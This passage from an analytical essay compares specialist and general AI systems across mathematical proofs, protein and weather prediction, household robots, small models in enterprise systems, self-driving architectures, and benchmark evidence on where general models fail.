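Specialist AI systems for mathematics were once purpose-built provers. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, a version of the general model Gemini scored 35 points working in ordinary language, though it also had some extra preparation for mathematics.

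The clearest case for general models is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) states that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or given a special system for searching through proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes the model as a language model trained for general reasoning. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which includes new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), these results came from an internal version of Astra, the model family that was to be OpenAI's next major release.

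The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, which showed that the equations for fluid motion can break down, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, all running one internal model, that found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. It doesn't specify how much of the model's training was mathematical. Although one model did the mathematics, the work was still divided. People gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems after an early success on a related equation, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

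In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers.

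A proof checker is about as narrow as a component can be. It doesn't come up with proofs, but it can determine whether a step is valid with more certainty than a language model can. General models have taken over the search for proofs, which has made these checkers more important. Gowda's scene editor divides its work similarly.

### Proteins and weather

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting still use specialist networks rather than general models. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast (2023) has only about 37 million parameters and was trained on 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own machine-learning model into regular service in February 2025.

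These tasks suit specialists because the data is plentiful, fairly uniform and very unlike text. A GraphCast forecast consists of more than 200 quantities at each of about a million points on the globe. Training on meteorology books would probably do little to help a model predict them. A general model can get a forecast by calling the specialist as a tool.

The specialists have become broader within their own fields, though, and in molecular biology and weather forecasting they are replacing narrower ones. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It predicted how drug-like molecules bind to proteins more accurately than standard tools built only for that task. Microsoft trained Aurora on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms.

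### Household robots

Specialists also did better in a robotics study, although the reasons are less clear. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested simulated robots on 100 household chores, with ten attempts at each. It compared a generalist model trained on all 100 chores with specialist versions of the same design trained on groups of chores.

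| System | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Chores completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 272 | 70 |
| Several models, each for some chores | 406 | 80 |
| Several models, plus a coordinator that diagnoses and corrects mistakes | 454 | 88 |

The success rate rose from 27.2% to 40.6%, but specialisation was only one of the changes. The researchers also used earlier tests to choose the model and execution settings for each chore. If four models each have a true success rate of 30% on a chore and make ten attempts each, the best of the four will score about 45% on average, purely by luck. The researchers fixed their choices before the reported test, but this removes that luck only if the test uses new versions of the chores. Several models also have more parameters in total than one, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the designs with equal parameters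 and computation.

Routing was also easy, because the benchmark identifies each chore and a fixed list assigns it to a model. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work out which chore it was facing, and it would have no model for a chore missing from the list.

Much of the specialists' strength came from broad training. In a separate test on 12 chores, models succeeded 39.7% of the time when they started from a robot model trained on all 100 chores, and 13.3% when they started from a general vision-language model. This supports Barnett's picture of specialists built on a shared base better than the idea of building each one separately.

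Dividing a single chore into steps did not help. The researchers trained one version to follow the full instruction alone and another to follow it along with a prompt naming the current step. The version with step prompts completed 37 of 120 attempts, and the other completed 55. A likely reason, according to the study, is that a robot can complete the step "pick up the bottle" but hold the bottle in a way that makes pouring impossible. Whether a step went well depends partly on the next one, as it did for Dietterich's robot with two doors.

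General models are also improving at robotics. According to the same study, GPT-6 Astra, without training on the particular tasks, ranked above 40 publicly available robot models in another evaluation, RoboDojo. Precise and fast movements are still difficult for it.

### The case for small models in companies

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) argue in *Position* that companies overuse large language models. They want small models to turn messy requests into structured data, databases to hold the facts, and ordinary programs to apply the rules. Large models would help write those rules in advance but not handle daily requests.

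Part of the argument is that a model with a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information, and a company's contracts, prices and policies keep changing. Singh and colleagues write the correct answer as $Y = h(X, Z)$, where $X$ is the request and $Z$ is whatever the system has to look up. If $Z$ affects the answer and $X$ doesn't determine $Z$, a model that sees only $X$ can't always be right.

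Suppose a shop gives 60% of its customers 30 days to return goods and the rest 60 days, depending on their contracts. A model that is given only the customer's question does best by always answering "30 days", and it is wrong 40% of the time. A divided system could instead use a small model to find the customer number in the message and a program to look up the contract. If the small model misreads 5% of the numbers, the system is wrong at most 5% of the time. Singh and colleagues prove that the divided system makes fewer errors whenever its misreading rate is below the other model's unavoidable error rate, provided the database is correct and the program applies the rules properly.

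The theorem compares the divided system with a small model that has no database. A large model with access to the same contracts might misread only 2% of the numbers, and would then beat both. The result is a good argument for using databases, but not for using small models. If anything, the limit on capacity affects small models more.

The case for small models therefore depends on cost. Singh and colleagues calculate how many requests it takes to recover the extra cost of building the divided system:

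$$N^* = \frac{\Delta C_{\text{build}}}{\Delta C_{\text{run}} + \lambda\,\Delta R}$$

Here $\Delta C_{\text{build}}$ is the extra building cost, $\Delta C_{\text{run}}$ is the saving per request, $\Delta R$ is the reduction in the failure rate, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a failure. The earlier small model cost \$20,000 to adapt and saved 0.8 cents per request, and we assume that each failure costs \$5.

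| Failure rate of the small model's system, compared with the large model | Requests needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points lower | about 1.5 million |
| the same | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 percentage points higher | about 6.7 million |
| 0.16 percentage points higher | never |

A difference of one or two failures per thousand requests can determine which system is cheaper, and a company would need a large test to measure it. The break-even formula also omits operating costs, which Singh and colleagues include in their total. A system with more parts will often cost more to maintain.

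The argument also assumes that looking up facts, applying rules and understanding language are nearly separate problems. Singh and colleagues include a term for interactions between them, but treat it as negligible once the system has retrieved the facts and run its tools. That seems reasonable for reading invoices, but they list other tasks for which their design is a poor fit, including long plans whose steps emerge along the way and decisions with ambiguous criteria.

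Their case is theoretical, so Gowda's experiment is useful evidence. Ordinary software greatly helped his smallest model but barely helped his best one. A company that has to use a small model should probably take this advice, but one that can afford a large model has less to gain.

### Self-driving cars

Engineers have argued for more than 35 years about whether self-driving systems should use separate modules or be trained end to end. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a van from camera images. Most later teams divided the work among a perception module that found the objects around the car, a prediction module that estimated where they would go, and a planner that chose a path. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network trained on the driving itself, which is a generalist only in the sense that it does the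 whole driving task.

A self-driving car with separate perception and planning modules can lose information between them. Suppose a shape behind a parked van has a 20% chance of being a child. If the perception module reports only objects that are more than 50% certain, the planner treats the road as clear and the car keeps its speed, although even a 2% chance would be a good reason to slow down. Engineers can fix this case by having the perception module pass on the probability too. But the camera may also have recorded a ball rolling into the street, or another driver waving the car through, and the list of objects may have no place for either. In the Tempe crash, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her classification changed.

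Separate training also loses information about which errors matter most to the whole system. If developers score a perception module on its average accuracy in locating objects, half a metre of error counts the same for a distant parked car as for a cyclist just ahead. If they train the whole system on driving, errors that affect the self-driving car's path count for more.

End-to-end training also has problems. A few seconds of recorded driving provide only one example of a good path, while the same scene may contain dozens of objects for people to label. A network can also learn to copy human drivers by relying on the wrong cues. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined a popular test that compares a planned path with the one a human driver took. A planner given little more than the car's recent motion scored about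 as well as planners that used the cameras. Going straight at the current speed is usually right, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a system can drive.

Some designs keep the modules but train them together. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) connects modules for tracking, mapping and prediction with learned features instead of a short list of objects, and trains them all to improve the final plan. The system did better than earlier ones, but on the same kind of test.

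At the start of 2026, the leading self-driving companies used systems closer to end-to-end training than to the older design of separate modules. In 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network trained end to end on video. Waymo's driverless cars, as the company described them in December 2025, combine both approaches. Their components exchange learned features, so training can adjust the whole system at once. But the components also produce an explicit description of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path.

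The safety records of Waymo and Tesla can't show which design is better, because the companies also differ in their sensors and in how much they rely on human drivers. Waymo uses laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, and its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla relies on cameras, and most of its cars still need a driver to supervise. Waymo's design does suggest that a boundary between modules can help people inspect a system even when information no longer has to pass through that boundary.

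### The gaps in general models

Replacing several components with one general model removes the gaps between them, but the model has gaps of its own. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

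The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Part of that drop comes from having 16 chances to fail instead of one. But GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and if its mistakes had been random, it would have got only $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$ of the families fully right. It did much better because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

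These gaps are hard to predict. Anyone could find the gap in the hospital's dosing programs for children by reading the three age ranges, but a general model has no such list. Testing it on similar questions may not reveal the gap either. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried one question from such a family would have a 75% chance of missing the problem.

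Human judgement about what is difficult is also a poor guide to what models will get wrong. Across 19 types of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' worst types. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, so a developer can at least expect trouble with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on visual questions only from 67% to 70%, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions.

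One model's failure may be the best predictor of another's. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11 failures. Developers can use other models' failures to find weak points in their own model before it reaches customers. But a general model from another company may be a poor backup, because it may share the same weak points. The models usually gave no warning when they failed. Among the failures that the researchers examined, Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39%, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

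The exam exaggerates how often these failures occur in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether people are consistent across the variants. The results are therefore better evidence about where general models fail than about whether people are more reliable.

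A gap between specialist components is usually larger than a gap in a general model. The dosing programs fail every eight-year-old, while a general model may fail one picture and succeed on three that look much like it. But people can often find the larger gap before anything goes wrong, by comparing the list of components with the cases that might arrive. They have to find most of a general model's gaps by testing. They can then add a specialist, such as a program that counts objects, but the system still has to recognise which pictures to send to it.
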